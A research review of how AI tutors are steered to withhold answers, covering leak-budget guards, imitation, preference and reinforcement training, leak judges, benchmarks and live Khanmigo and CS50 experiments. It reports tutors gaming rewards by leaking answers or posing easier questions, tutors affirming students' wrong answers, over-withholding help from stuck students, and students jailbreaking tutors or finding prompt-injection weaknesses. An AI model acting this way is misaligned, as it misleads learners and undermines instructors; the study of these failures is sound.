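A guard can eliminate leaks by replacing every reply, including those that would have helped honest students, so a leak rate means little without a measure of how the guard affected those students. An over-blocking rate is also insufficient on its own, because an unrestricted chatbot never blocks a reply.

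*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) shows how one setting affects both numbers. The paper's software records what the tutor has revealed to each student across all conversations and estimates which solution steps the student could now work out. It withholds a reply if those steps would include the final answer or exceed a set share of the solution, called the budget. Steps the student has already completed don't count, so students who make progress keep getting help. The table shows results for simulated students.

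| Budget | Attempts to collect the answer piece by piece that succeeded | Problems that a weaker honest student finished |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.6% | 85.9% |
| 50% | 24.6% | 94.0% |
| 75% | 33.0% | 95.2% |

Reducing the budget from 75% to 50% prevents a fair number of leaks and hinders honest students very little. A further cut to 25% prevents more leaks but leaves many more honest students stuck. If students tried to extract the answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the honest students were all like the weaker one in the simulation, the second cut would prevent about 11 leaks and leave honest students with about 73 more unfinished problems. Some instructors might accept that in a graded assignment, but it seems a poor tradeoff for ordinary practice.

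Studies also disagree about what counts as a leak, so their leak rates are hard to compare. Pisan's ladder allows a worked example of a different problem at H5. Muttineni and colleagues count such an example as a leak if it is the student's own problem with new numbers, because the student can copy the method. Either view can be right, depending on the learning objective. Showing the method is normal teaching if students are meant to practice applying it, but it gives away the main step if they are meant to find the method themselves.

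Earlier work on programming hints offers a good model for reporting because it gives both the quality of the hints and how often the software sent one. Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, had GPT-4 write hints for faulty Python programs and used the weaker GPT-3.5 as a simulated student to test whether the feedback was likely to help. The software withheld hints that failed. Human experts rated about 95% of the remaining hints as good, meaning correct, informative, easy to understand and not too detailed. The software sent a hint for just over 70% of programs, so more than a quarter of students would have received nothing, which the 95% figure alone does not show.

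Both failures are common enough to matter in real use. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college educators had configured, mostly for students. An LLM judge found that the chatbot gave the full answer too early in 8.6% of them. In 5.7%, it kept asking guiding questions when the student was clearly stuck or just needed a fact. These rates varied widely between chatbots. One gave early answers in about 54% of its conversations, while another asked too many guiding questions in 43%, so stricter limits would help the first chatbot but make the second worse.

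Liu and colleagues then added a standard set of instructions to ten of the chatbots to correct other common faults, such as overlong replies and asking several questions at once. They randomly assigned 200 college students to chat with the original or modified versions while playing the role of the intended user. Excessive guiding questions fell from 17.5% of conversations to 0.8%, but early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 conversations in each group, the rise could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off for the drop in guiding questions.

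## Training models to teach instead of solve

Further training adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to write replies, so that it tends to respond like a tutor. A system prompt that asks the model to teach, or a guard that replaces replies that reveal too much, leaves these parameters unchanged. Training can teach the model habits that are hard to write down as rules, such as how long to let a student struggle before giving a stronger hint.

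Training makes a teaching objective harder to change later. If a system prompt forbids worked examples, an instructor can allow them by editing one line. If training has built the ban into the model, someone has to prepare new training examples or a new scoring rule, retrain the model and test the result. Someone also has to repeat this work whenever a better base model appears. This may partly explain why only 15 of the 88 studies coded by Adak and colleagues trained a model specifically for tutoring.

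### Imitating tutors

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate tutors. Developers collect tutoring conversations and adjust the model's parameters to make each reply the tutor wrote more probable. *MathDial* (2023) presents conversations in which human teachers tutored simulated students on math word problems. Models trained on these conversations wrote better tutor replies than much larger models that were only prompted, but they did less well on problems outside the training data.

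SocraticLM, a mathematics tutor from 2024, was trained on about 35,000 conversations that language models had written by playing different roles. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) compared it with the model it started from in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They also trained their own tutor to imitate simulated conversations, using only those that LLM judges had approved. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training.

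| Test | SocraticLM | Their imitation tutor |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.2 → 65.1 | 77.9 → 79.3 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 89.3 → 84.4 | 86.8 → 79.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 81.2 → 80.4 | 75.4 → 66.0 |

Both tutors got worse at the mathematics they were supposed to teach. In conversations with a simulated student, SocraticLM gave away the solution 40.4% of the time and the imitation tutor 36.0%, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary model behind the imitation tutor. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* also reports that SocraticLM often agreed with students' false statements or let them pass. An LLM judge found 83 such errors in its conversations.

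Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, looked for the source of this kind of damage. Using the 648 biology conversations made for CLASS, they trained one copy of a model to write the tutor's messages and another to write the student's. The student copy also learned to make mistakes, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 41% on a science reasoning test and from 33% to 24% on a test of common false beliefs. The tutor copy scored 52% and 35%, about the same as the original model.

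Most of the harm came from training on the student's half of the dialogue, although Adak and colleagues summarize the result as harm from training on student-tutor dialogue. A developer can avoid much of it by not training the model to write the student's messages, but that doesn't fully protect a tutor. The tutor copy also lost some accuracy on the false-belief questions when it had to write out answers instead of choosing from a list, and the imitation tutor in the table lost accuracy in mathematics. One possible reason is that training a model to hold back solutions makes it worse at producing them when a test requires them.

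Sonkar and colleagues also put special markers around each student message during training to separate imitated mistakes from the model's own knowledge. This recovered roughly half of the average loss.

### Staff feedback on the CS50 Duck

The CS50 Duck, the AI tutor for Harvard's introductory computer science course, shows how much imitation can add to a prompt in a real product. About 211,000 students had used it by November 2024, at an average cost of $1.50 per student per year. *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) reports that the Duck was instructed not to write solutions, yet about 22% of its roughly 10 million replies contained blocks of code. Not all of these were solutions, but many needed only small changes to become one. The share rose from 20% to 25% when the course moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues blame "instruction dilution", in which a model loses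 track of individual rules in a long prompt.

The first attempt was a new prompt that told the tutor to ask leading questions and not to diagnose errors. Twenty-nine current and former teaching staff compared its replies with the old prompt's on 50 real student questions. They preferred the new prompt for requests to write code (54% to 41%) but slightly preferred the old one for debugging. The old prompt tended to help too readily, while the new one often gave too little support.

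The next comparison had three versions, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini:

- the original prompt
- the revised prompt with four example exchanges added
- a model retrained on 50 example conversations, which included polite refusals to write code and guided debugging

Seventy-two staff members chatted with pairs of these versions and made 480 comparisons. They preferred each of the newer versions to the original about 60% of the time. The retrained model did slightly better than the one with four examples, but the difference was within the margin of error.

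For an instructor, this is a fairly strong argument for trying examples in the prompt first. They worked about as well as retraining, and anyone can replace them in minutes. Retraining also limited Liu and colleagues to GPT-4o-mini, the only suitable model they could retrain at the time. The main advantage of retraining may be price, since a retrained model might need a much shorter prompt. The comparison involved staff, not students, so it doesn't show which version teaches better.

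### Learning from ranked replies

Imitation shows a model good replies but not what to avoid. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same message, one marked as better. For our binary search student, the better reply might be "What does the loop do once `lo` and `hi` are both 2?" and the worse one "Change `<` to `<=`." Training makes the first more probable relative to the second, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the new model from drifting too far.

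Someone has to decide which reply is better. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, automated the decision:

1. At each tutor turn in the MathDial conversations, they collected four candidate replies: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o and one each from two smaller models.
2. A separate model predicted the probability, *y*, that the student's next answer would be correct.
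3. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 10 on a rubric covering accuracy, progress, identifying the error, hinting, withholding the final answer and encouragement. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this grade is *r*.
4. The software combined the two as *wy* + (1 − *w*)*r*, with the weight *w* normally set to 0.5.
5. Two replies became a training pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1.

In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student has mistaken her $60 income for profit. GPT-4o works out the $5 profit on each half dozen and tells the student to recalculate the total. Its reply has a predicted 0.59 chance of a correct answer and a grade of 10, so it scores 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.795. The newly trained tutor asks, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" Its reply has a predicted chance of 0.84 and the same grade, so it scores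 0.92.

After training on 9,662 pairs, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B reached an average predicted chance of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its average grade was 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. A copy trained only to imitate the human tutors averaged 4.73, because many of their messages were short and only asked the student to try again.

These gains are partly circular because the same predictor and grader produced both the training pairs and the final scores. As a more independent check, two university students rated 50 turns without knowing who had written each reply. They gave the trained tutor 8.55 out of 10, GPT-4o 8.07 and the human tutors 7.36. They also ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer, but the two students' rankings agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.06, where 1 is perfect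 agreement).

A larger problem is that a tutor can most easily get a correct next answer by asking an easier question. In the strawberry problem, the trained tutor set up the calculation and left the student a division. A tutor could similarly ask our student "What is (0 + 2) // 2?", which almost anyone can answer without learning when the loop should stop. The rubric should discourage this, but a GPT-4o reply that Scarlatos and colleagues describe as providing half of the solution received full marks. They note that the trained tutor's questions usually required more than simple arithmetic.

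### Rewarding the whole conversation

Scoring each reply on its own can't account for a hint that helps the student five messages later. Reinforcement learning can, by letting the tutor hold whole conversations and rewarding the ones that end well. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off between rewards for each turn, which are easier to train on but easier to exploit, and delayed outcomes, which are closer to student learning but noisier.

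Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 math problems. For each problem, it had eight conversations of up to 16 turns with a simulated student, another small language model. The training then made the tutor's messages more probable in conversations that scored above the average of the eight, and less probable in the others. The score was:

```
r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ
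```

- `r` is the reward for the conversation.
- `r_sol` is the share of the student's attempts at the problem, made after the conversation, that are correct.
- `r_ped` is 1 if every LLM judge accepts the conversation and 0 if any of them rejects it. The judges check for leaked answers and for helpfulness.
- `λ` (lambda) is the penalty for a rejected conversation. It can be zero or any positive number.

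Suppose λ is 0.75 and the student makes ten attempts after each of two conversations. In the first, the tutor reveals the answer. All ten attempts are correct, but a judge rejects the conversation, so the reward is 1 + (0 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.25. In the second, the tutor gives only hints. The judges accept the conversation and six attempts are correct, so the reward is 0.6 + (1 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.6. Training therefore favors the hints.

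If λ were 0, the rewards would be 1 and 0.6, and training would favor giving the answer. In general, leaking the answer increases the reward whenever it raises the student's success by more than λ. If λ is above 1, leaking always lowers the reward, because success can't rise by more than 1.

The researchers trained a separate tutor for each value of λ and tested it on 500 new problems. The middle column shows how much the student's success rate rose from before the conversation to after it.

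| Tutor | Rise in success (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |

Increasing λ from 0 to 1.5 removes most leaks but reduces the student's improvement by about 15 points. The tutor with λ = 1 did worse on both measures than those with 0.75 and 1.25, so a developer can't set the weight once and trust the result. Each new weight also requires another round of training, whereas the budget in *Leaks by Installments* is set in software outside the model.

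Reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's own abilities less than imitation does. One version lost only 0.7 points on grade-school word problems and 1.8 on harder mathematics. But on a separate benchmark for tutors, the λ = 0.75 version's problem-solving accuracy fell from 87% to 79%, close to the imitation tutor's 77%. The claim that this training preserves reasoning holds for only some versions and tests.

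The reward also has a basic flaw as a measure of learning. The simulated student retries the same problem with the conversation still in its context, so it can copy anything the tutor revealed. Even when it copies nothing, success on that problem doesn't show that it could solve a different one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test on new problems.

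*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) addresses this flaw with a training method called EDUARDO, which changes the test so that telling the student the answer no longer raises the reward. Without additional conditions that the paper calls gates, however, the tutor still gave the solution in 61% of conversations, and the simulated student gained just as much. The training still needs an explicit rule against giving the solution, because removing the reward for doing so does not discourage it.

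*PEARL* (2026) expands the teaching-quality part of the reward by scoring whole conversations on correctness, teaching process and emotional support, instead of giving a single yes or no. The scoring takes into account how the student's state changes, and a separate method balances these goals during training. This describes good tutoring more fully, but it gives an instructor more settings to get right and a tutor more chances to score well without helping a student.

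### Training a model to follow teaching instructions

All these methods build one idea of good teaching into the model. Google took a different approach with LearnLM after asking schools, education companies and its own product teams what they needed. According to *LearnLM* (2024), these groups disagreed too much about ideal tutoring for a single definition to work. Most wanted a model that would reliably follow their own instructions, even when a student tried to get around them. Google also concluded that retraining a model for each product was impractical because of cost, maintenance and the rapid improvement of base models.

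LearnLM therefore learned to follow whatever teaching instructions appear in the system prompt. For our binary search student, two training examples might look like this:

| Instruction in the system prompt | Reply the training should favor |
|---|---|
| Never identify the faulty symbol. Ask for a trace. | "What does the loop do once `lo` and `hi` are both 2?" |
| If the student has made a serious attempt, correct it and explain why. | "Use `<=`, because one element is still left to check when `lo` equals `hi`." |

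The two replies would conflict if the model had to learn a single policy. Attached to different instructions, they teach it to read the instruction. The training had three main parts:

1. In the imitation stage, every example conversation began with its own instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Vague instructions did harm, because they didn't help predict the tutor's replies and the model learned to ignore them.
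2. People then judged replies by how well they followed the instruction. Their judgments trained a reward model, which scored LearnLM's replies during reinforcement learning. This stage improved instruction following much more than imitation did.
3. Google mixed the teaching data into the general training of its Gemini models instead of adding a separate stage at the end. This was meant to keep LearnLM from losing other skills, such as reasoning and factual accuracy.

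An instructor can change LearnLM's objective by editing the prompt, which avoids most of the cost of retraining but still requires writing good instructions. The approach is also meant to counter some models' tendency to follow the user over the system prompt.

To test LearnLM, teaching experts played learners in 49 scenarios and talked to LearnLM and a competing model under the same instructions. Other experts then compared the conversations on a seven-point scale. Their average preference for LearnLM was 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures measure the strength of preference, not the share of comparisons won. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because LearnLM was built from that model, so the difference reflects the teaching data.

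The experts who had played the learners were less impressed, showing no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude or Gemini. When they preferred LearnLM, they often said that the other tutor gave away answers or challenged them less, although one complained that LearnLM withheld answers when the student clearly needed them. A newer LearnLM model also tended to withhold answers in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests. It leaked only 0.9% of solutions but raised the simulated student's success by just 4.3 points.

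All the models in Google's comparison date from 2024, and Google has since added some of LearnLM's training data to its main Gemini models. The LearnLM team says it is unclear how well ratings of teaching quality predict learning. A later classroom trial, described below, tested LearnLM with students.

### Adjusting a tutor's style inside the model

A steering vector changes a model's behavior but not its parameters or prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that software adds to the activations to change the model's replies in a particular way.

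Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, used this method to reproduce the styles of 21 human math tutors. They first trained a model on all the tutors' conversations, so that it wrote like an average tutor. They then paired each real message with the average model's version and learned a vector that made the real message more probable. In simplified form, the adjustment is:

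```
new activations = activations + α · δ · v
```

Here `v` is the vector that all the tutors share, `δ` is each tutor's separate strength, and `α` is a setting that the developer can adjust while the tutor is in use, without new training. Tutors with a low `δ` tended to be warm and to explain each step, those in the middle were brisker, and the one at the high end mostly moved the student toward finishing.

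In the main part of a conversation, an LLM judge found the adjusted reply closer to the real tutor's style 58.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. At the start of conversations, where most messages are greetings, the adjusted replies were less similar in meaning to the real tutor's.

This improvement may owe little to individual tutors' styles. The published training details suggest that the strengths typically differed by only about 10% between tutors, so the vector pushed the model in almost the same way for everyone. It may mainly have made the replies sound more like a human tutor and less like the average model. Lee and colleagues used no human raters and didn't compare the method with describing the style in a prompt. In one example, the adjusted tutor told a student that a wrong answer was right.

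Steering vectors are therefore still far from letting instructors set learning objectives. They also require access to a model's activations, which instructors don't have with a chatbot like ChatGPT.

### Simulated students and real ones

Both the ranked replies and the rewarded conversations depend on a model of the student. If that model responds to hints differently from real students, training will produce a tutor suited to the model instead of to them. For example, a language model playing a beginner may already know the mathematics and recover after a hint that would leave a real student stuck, so the tutor would learn that vague hints are enough.

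In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such simulations match real behavior. They gave language models the beginnings of real online tutoring conversations with middle-school students and had the models write the student's next message. One method used a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. The table shows how often the simulated message matched the real one.

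| Simulated student | Same type of message | Right or wrong when the real student was | Same mistake, when the real student made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the adapted prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the real student behaved | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Small model trained on real student messages | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The prompted models wrote too many correct answers, asked for information too often and rarely just acknowledged what the tutor had said. Their messages were also too long, with one prompted version averaging eleven words per message compared with about four for real students. Training on real messages made the simulation more realistic in most respects, but it still almost never predicted a student's actual mistake. Adding a summary that described the student's errors in advance raised the success rate only to 19%.

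This is a strict test, because two real students in the same position would often write different things too. It also used a different model from the one that played the student in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training. A simulated student can be useful without predicting exact messages, as long as it improves after good hints and not after bad ones, which the study didn't test directly. But tutors are there to correct mistakes, so a simulated student that makes different mistakes from real students is a poor basis for learning which hint to give.

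The CS50 team also couldn't generate realistic enough student messages to automate its tests of longer conversations, so it relied on staff who had recently taken the course.

One option is to train a better simulated student first. *StudentSim* (2026) tests this by training two copies of a chess tutor with reinforcement learning, changing only the source of the rewards. One copy got its rewards from GPT-5.4 prompted to act as a student, and the other from a specially trained student model.

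Developers sometimes check a simulation by replacing one simulated student with another. *EducationQ* (2025) did this while ranking language models as teachers, and the rankings barely changed across three student models. This makes it less likely that the rankings depended on one student model's quirks. But all three were prompted language models, and if hints help them all more than they help real students, the rankings would be consistent but still wrong for real students.

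## Whether tutors keep to their limits, and how students respond

Most of the evidence so far on withholding answers comes from scripted messages and simulated students. Real students have deadlines, and they can spend a semester looking for weaknesses in a tutor. Several groups have published results from real students using steered tutors, but those results depend on how each group counted leaked answers.

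### Counting leaked answers

Developers often count leaked answers with an LLM judge that compares each reply with a stored solution. Google published an early prompt for this in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024). The judge reads the question, the solution, the correct answer and the tutor's reply, writes a rationale, then decides yes or no whether the reply reveals the answer or solution in any form. With a second prompt, the judge checks whether the reply gives the student a useful next step without revealing the solution, so an empty reply can't score well on both.

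Teams define a leak differently. Udeshi and colleagues at Khan Academy count one only if the tutor gives the final answer before the student has submitted an attempt, so a reply that gives the whole method but leaves the last calculation to the student might not count. Ahtisham and colleagues' "direct answer" category covers any direct response to a student's explicit question or request for information, so their figure of 50.7% for GPT 5.6 may include replies that supplied one fact and left the problem unsolved.

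Whether a tutor gives away solutions also depends on how the student behaves. Adak and colleagues distinguish ordinary leakage, which happens because developers train models to be helpful, from adversarial leakage, which happens when a student deliberately pressures the tutor. A tutor can be good at avoiding one kind and bad at avoiding the other.

The judges also make mistakes. When Khan Academy compared its leak judge's labels with human labels, the judge had missed 29% of the replies that gave away an answer and wrongly flagged 3% of those that didn't. The table shows how these error rates would affect the count for two hypothetical tutors.

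| Per 1,000 replies | Tutor that leaks in 10% | Tutor that leaks in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 100 | 10 |
| Leaks the judge catches | 71 | 7 |
| False alarms | 27 | 30 |
| Leak rate the judge reports | 9.8% | 3.7% |

The second tutor leaks 90% less often, but the judge's raw count would fall by only about 62%, and most of the leaks it reported for that tutor would be false alarms. Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for these errors. The correction works only if the judge is equally accurate on every version of the tutor. If a new version leaks more subtly, the judge may miss more than 29% of its leaks, and even the corrected rate will be too low.

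Khan Academy also tests new versions of its tutor on 63 real moments when the tutor gave away an answer. It kept only cases that both the judge and a human expert had labeled as leaks, so the test excludes any leaks the judge missed.

### Benchmarks for teaching

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can measure more of teaching than whether a tutor leaks answers. For *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model that can tell expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy. They found that skill at solving problems does not immediately translate into good teaching. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *From Solver to Tutor*, using six teaching principles for mathematics up to eighth grade. Leading models did well on tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply principles such as challenge and feedback,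 so an instructor can't choose a tutor by its mathematics scores.

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with student messages designed to provoke bad tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some tests used a single message and others a conversation of five to eight turns. On single messages, Qwen2.5-72B gave away answers in 37.9% of its chemistry replies, while the lowest rates among the models were 14% to 16%. One language model judged whether replies gave away answers, whereas the main measure, the rate of harmful replies, used a majority vote of three.

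In only one of the study's 11 categories of harm, "pedagogical relationship", the reported failure rate rose from 17.7% with single messages to 77.8% in conversations. This category covers students trusting the AI too much, depending on it or becoming attached to it. Across all categories, the average failure rate rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. The conversations escalate by design, so the results show how models respond to growing pressure, not how ordinary tutoring changes over time.

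Another category is more relevant to steered tutors because it covers students who bypass thinking or outsource their assignments. Averaged over the three subjects, the ten openly available models failed in 76% of single-message tests in this category and in 80% of conversations. GPT-5-mini, the only closed model, failed in 31% of single-message tests and 82% of conversations, so testing it only on single messages would badly overestimate how well it resists a persistent student.

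### How few studies measure learning

Most research can't tell whether a tutor that withholds answers also helps students learn. Adak and colleagues ranked the 88 studies in their survey by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports:

- 76 assess at least the quality of the teaching.
- 27 go further and measure an effect on the student's later work or behavior.
- 10 directly measure human learning.
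- 1 measures whether learning transfers to new material or lasts until a delayed test.

Adak and colleagues point out that these are not failure rates, since a paper about simulated students, for example, doesn't need to test human learning. But even among the 62 studies with an explicit teaching policy, which come closer to claiming that a tutor works, only 10 measured human learning. The survey stops at August 31, 2026, so it misses later trials such as *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026).

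### Khan Academy's experiments on Khanmigo

Khan Academy tests changes to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in live experiments, and ran more than 40 in five months. Apart from the classifier test, the experiments Udeshi and colleagues describe concern the feature that helps students with Khan Academy's own practice questions. In most experiments, the software randomly assigned each conversation to the old or new version, usually for one or two weeks.

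The main measure of success for this feature is next-item correctness. This is how often a student who has used Khanmigo correctly answers another question in the same exercise during the same session, counting only questions attempted without Khanmigo's help. It is a more direct measure of learning than a leak rate, but it tests the same skill almost immediately. A change to the tutor could also affect which students try the next question alone, and so change the score even if nobody learned more.

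The table shows six of the experiments. All changes are relative to the old version, and the most important figures include 95% margins of error.

| Change to Khanmigo | Answers given away before an attempt | Other reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed the guidance from a math-checking step | −85.5% (±5.6) | Cognitive engagement −18.1% (±7.5), messages per conversation +7.7% |
| Added the student's mastery level | −55.2% (±7.4) | Messages +2.8%, simpler wording |
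| Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for replies | −96.7% (±4.7) | Messages +9.9% |
| Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for the math-checking step | None reported | Next-item correctness +3.4% (±3.4), cognitive engagement +19.3% (±12.1), messages −3.5% |
| Added mastery of prerequisite skills, with instructions to review weak ones | None reported | Next-item correctness +2.7% (±2.5) |
| Added the student's recent attempts | None reported | Next-item correctness +3.4% (±3.8), messages +2.5% (±2.7) |

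Before each of Khanmigo's replies, a separate model call checked the mathematics in the student's message and advised the tutor on what to do next. The first experiment removed this advice, which Udeshi and colleagues believe was diluting the tutor's main instructions. Khanmigo then gave away far fewer answers and began its replies about 8% sooner.

The same change lowered cognitive engagement, the measure of active thinking that Khan Academy also used in its classifier test. Udeshi and colleagues suggest that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it, and each new request counted as passive behavior. If so, engagement fell because the tutor was withholding answers as intended. But this explanation comes from observing conversations rather than a further test, and some students may have stopped trying.

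The second experiment gave the tutor the student's mastery of the skill, on a five-level scale from unfamiliar to mastered, and added only the instruction "Please tailor your tutoring style." This cut answer-giving by more than half, which is a good reason to include a line like `STUDENT RECORD` in a tutor's configuration. Khan Academy can do this easily because it already holds students' practice histories, but an instructor writing a prompt for a general chatbot usually has no such record.

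Changing the model had the largest effect, and the team didn't adapt the prompt to the new model for that comparison. But newer models don't always leak solutions less, as the CS50 Duck's move to GPT-4o showed.

None of the three changes that sharply reduced answer-giving came with a reported gain in next-item correctness, the measure closest to learning. Withholding answers may still help, because a benefit of a few percent could fall within the margin of error or appear only on a later test.

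The gains in next-item correctness that Udeshi and colleagues report are statistically weak. They list the effect of adding recent attempts as significant, but its interval runs from −0.4% to +7.2%, which includes zero. The gain from changing the math-checking model is barely significant. With 40 experiments, about two would appear to change next-item correctness by chance if none had a real effect. The team says its improvements have together raised next-item correctness by 10% and cognitive engagement by 14%.

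The paper gives relative reductions in answer-giving without starting rates, so it is also hard to judge how much the reductions matter in practice. An 85.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of cases to about 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%.

### Students find new ways to get answers

Some students try to coax Khanmigo into giving them the answer. Udeshi and colleagues found that whenever a change made this harder, students quickly discovered other ways to do it. The rate of answer-giving therefore drops each time Khan Academy introduces a change, then rises as students adapt, but stays below its earlier level.

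In an experiment lasting one or two weeks, students are still unfamiliar with a new limit. Assigning conversations, rather than students, to the strict or lenient version may add to the problem. A student who got the strict version in one conversation could get the lenient one in the next, and so had less reason to learn how to get around the strict one. The lasting effects are therefore probably smaller than the reductions of 85.5% and 96.7%.

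A fixed set of test messages like Pisan's can't include approaches that students haven't invented yet, which limits what a developer can learn from it. Developers could add new attempts from real conversations as they appear and measure the leak rate again a month or two after each change.

The older software that Baker's students gamed had only a few buttons, so its developers might have been able to list the ways to exploit it. Such a list is impossible for a language model because students can send it any message they can write.

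### How many students want the full solution

Students ask outright for a solution in only a minority of messages. Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026), in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, studied a Python tutor for business students in Linz, Austria, that was supposed to give hints and questions instead of complete code. They classified 304 interactions. Students explicitly asked for an implementation in 47 of them (15%) and for an explanation of a concept in 61 (20%). In another 31, they pasted code without asking anything.

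That 15% is higher than the shares in the PeteChat and CodeAid samples, but it may not represent all use of the tutor because the researchers left out messages students sent with the tutor's access to their code or task switched on. They also don't report how many of the 47 requests succeeded.

In a survey, 39 students mostly agreed that the tutor avoided complete solutions (4.18 out of 5). They agreed less that they could turn its hints into their own solution (3.36), and only slightly favored it over general chatbots as a learning aid (3.38).

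The demand for solutions looks much larger when researchers count students instead of messages and make the solution easy to get. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave students in a large programming course a tutor that normally explained concepts without writing code. Once a student had started a chat, a "See Solution" button removed this restriction. Instructors told students they were welcome to use the button, and there was no penalty for using it.

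Half of the 885 students never pressed the button, 36% used it on one or two of the three problems, and 14% used it on all three. This last group averaged 66 on the course's supervised paper exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the other groups. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to open every solution.

This doesn't show that seeing solutions lowered anyone's exam marks. The study covered one lab late in the course, and students who were already struggling had more reason to press the button. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point.

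Many students said they used the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Some said they were short of time, and some admitted to being lazy. One asked the instructors not to "give us the option to be lazy". Time pressure seems to have mattered less than these comments suggest, because about half of students used the button whether they started the lab midweek or on the last day. Only those who started on the first day used it noticeably less (35%). Some students who avoided the button said using it felt like cheating, even though the course allowed it.

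The design of the lab probably increased the demand for solutions. The restricted tutor didn't receive the problem description, while the model behind the button did. In the first task, students were also told to ask the tutor to write a function, which it would refuse to do. On that task, 39% opened the solution, compared with 17% on the second. The second task used a program with a single error in the starting value of a loop, much like the boundary error in our binary search, and students were told to paste the code into the chat.

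A compulsory limit would make little difference to the half of the class who chose to keep the restriction. It would mostly affect weaker students, who are the most likely to copy a solution but also the most likely to need more than a hint. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the tutor unlocks the solution after a student has been stuck for a long time.

### When a student stays stuck

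Ahtisham and colleagues analyzed 1,260 chemistry tutoring sessions that show why such a compromise might help. The tutor was instructed never to solve the problem, to ask one question at a time and to give increasingly specific hints after mistakes. The researchers looked at how the value of each kind of reply changed the longer a student stayed stuck.

When a student first got stuck, the predicted chance that their next message would be fully correct was 20 points higher if the tutor asked a scripted question. By the fourth stuck message in a row, this advantage had shrunk to 3 points, while the advantage for addressing the student's error had grown from 5 points to 12. The tutor sometimes kept asking questions even though it was instructed to make its hints more specific.

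In 20% of the sessions, students left after fewer than ten messages without reaching the calculation. When these students were discussing which concepts the problem required, the conversation stayed on that topic 74% of the time. After they had moved on to planning a strategy, it went back to concepts 60% of the time, compared with 18% for students who reached the calculation or the final check. The tutor's script determined what to discuss next, so these students kept getting questions about concepts they couldn't supply.

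These results are observational, and some of the students who left early might have given up with any tutor. The researchers see giving more specific help after repeated failure as an idea to test in a randomized comparison. It would be easy to implement, because software can count the messages in which a student is stuck and allow more specific help after two or three.

Banning answers alone doesn't solve this problem. Ahtisham and colleagues gave GPT 5.6 the same 150 moments when students were stuck and told it to guide the student instead of giving the answer. It asked a follow-up question every time and never gave even a partial answer, but its replies used only three combinations of teaching moves, compared with 51 for the tutor in the course. The course tutor ran on the older GPT-4o, so the two differed in model as well as instructions.

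### Rules for the student

A developer can also restrict how students use the tutor. The tutor in *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) allows each student eight queries a day in an introductory computer science course at Ashoka University in India. Before getting help, students must describe their current approach, explain what they have tried and identify what they don't understand. Afterward, they write what they learned or what is still unclear. If they remain confused, they can pass the whole conversation to an instructor.

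Sunil and Thakkar report that over three weeks, students went from vague complaints that their code didn't work to precise questions, such as whether a recursive function would stop. About 75% consistently wrote useful reflections. But the software required this kind of question, so students may only have learned to fill in the form. The study had no comparison group and did not test learning.

Some students tried to avoid the reflection step or reworded requests that the tutor had refused. In their own tests, the developers also found minor vulnerabilities to prompt injection.

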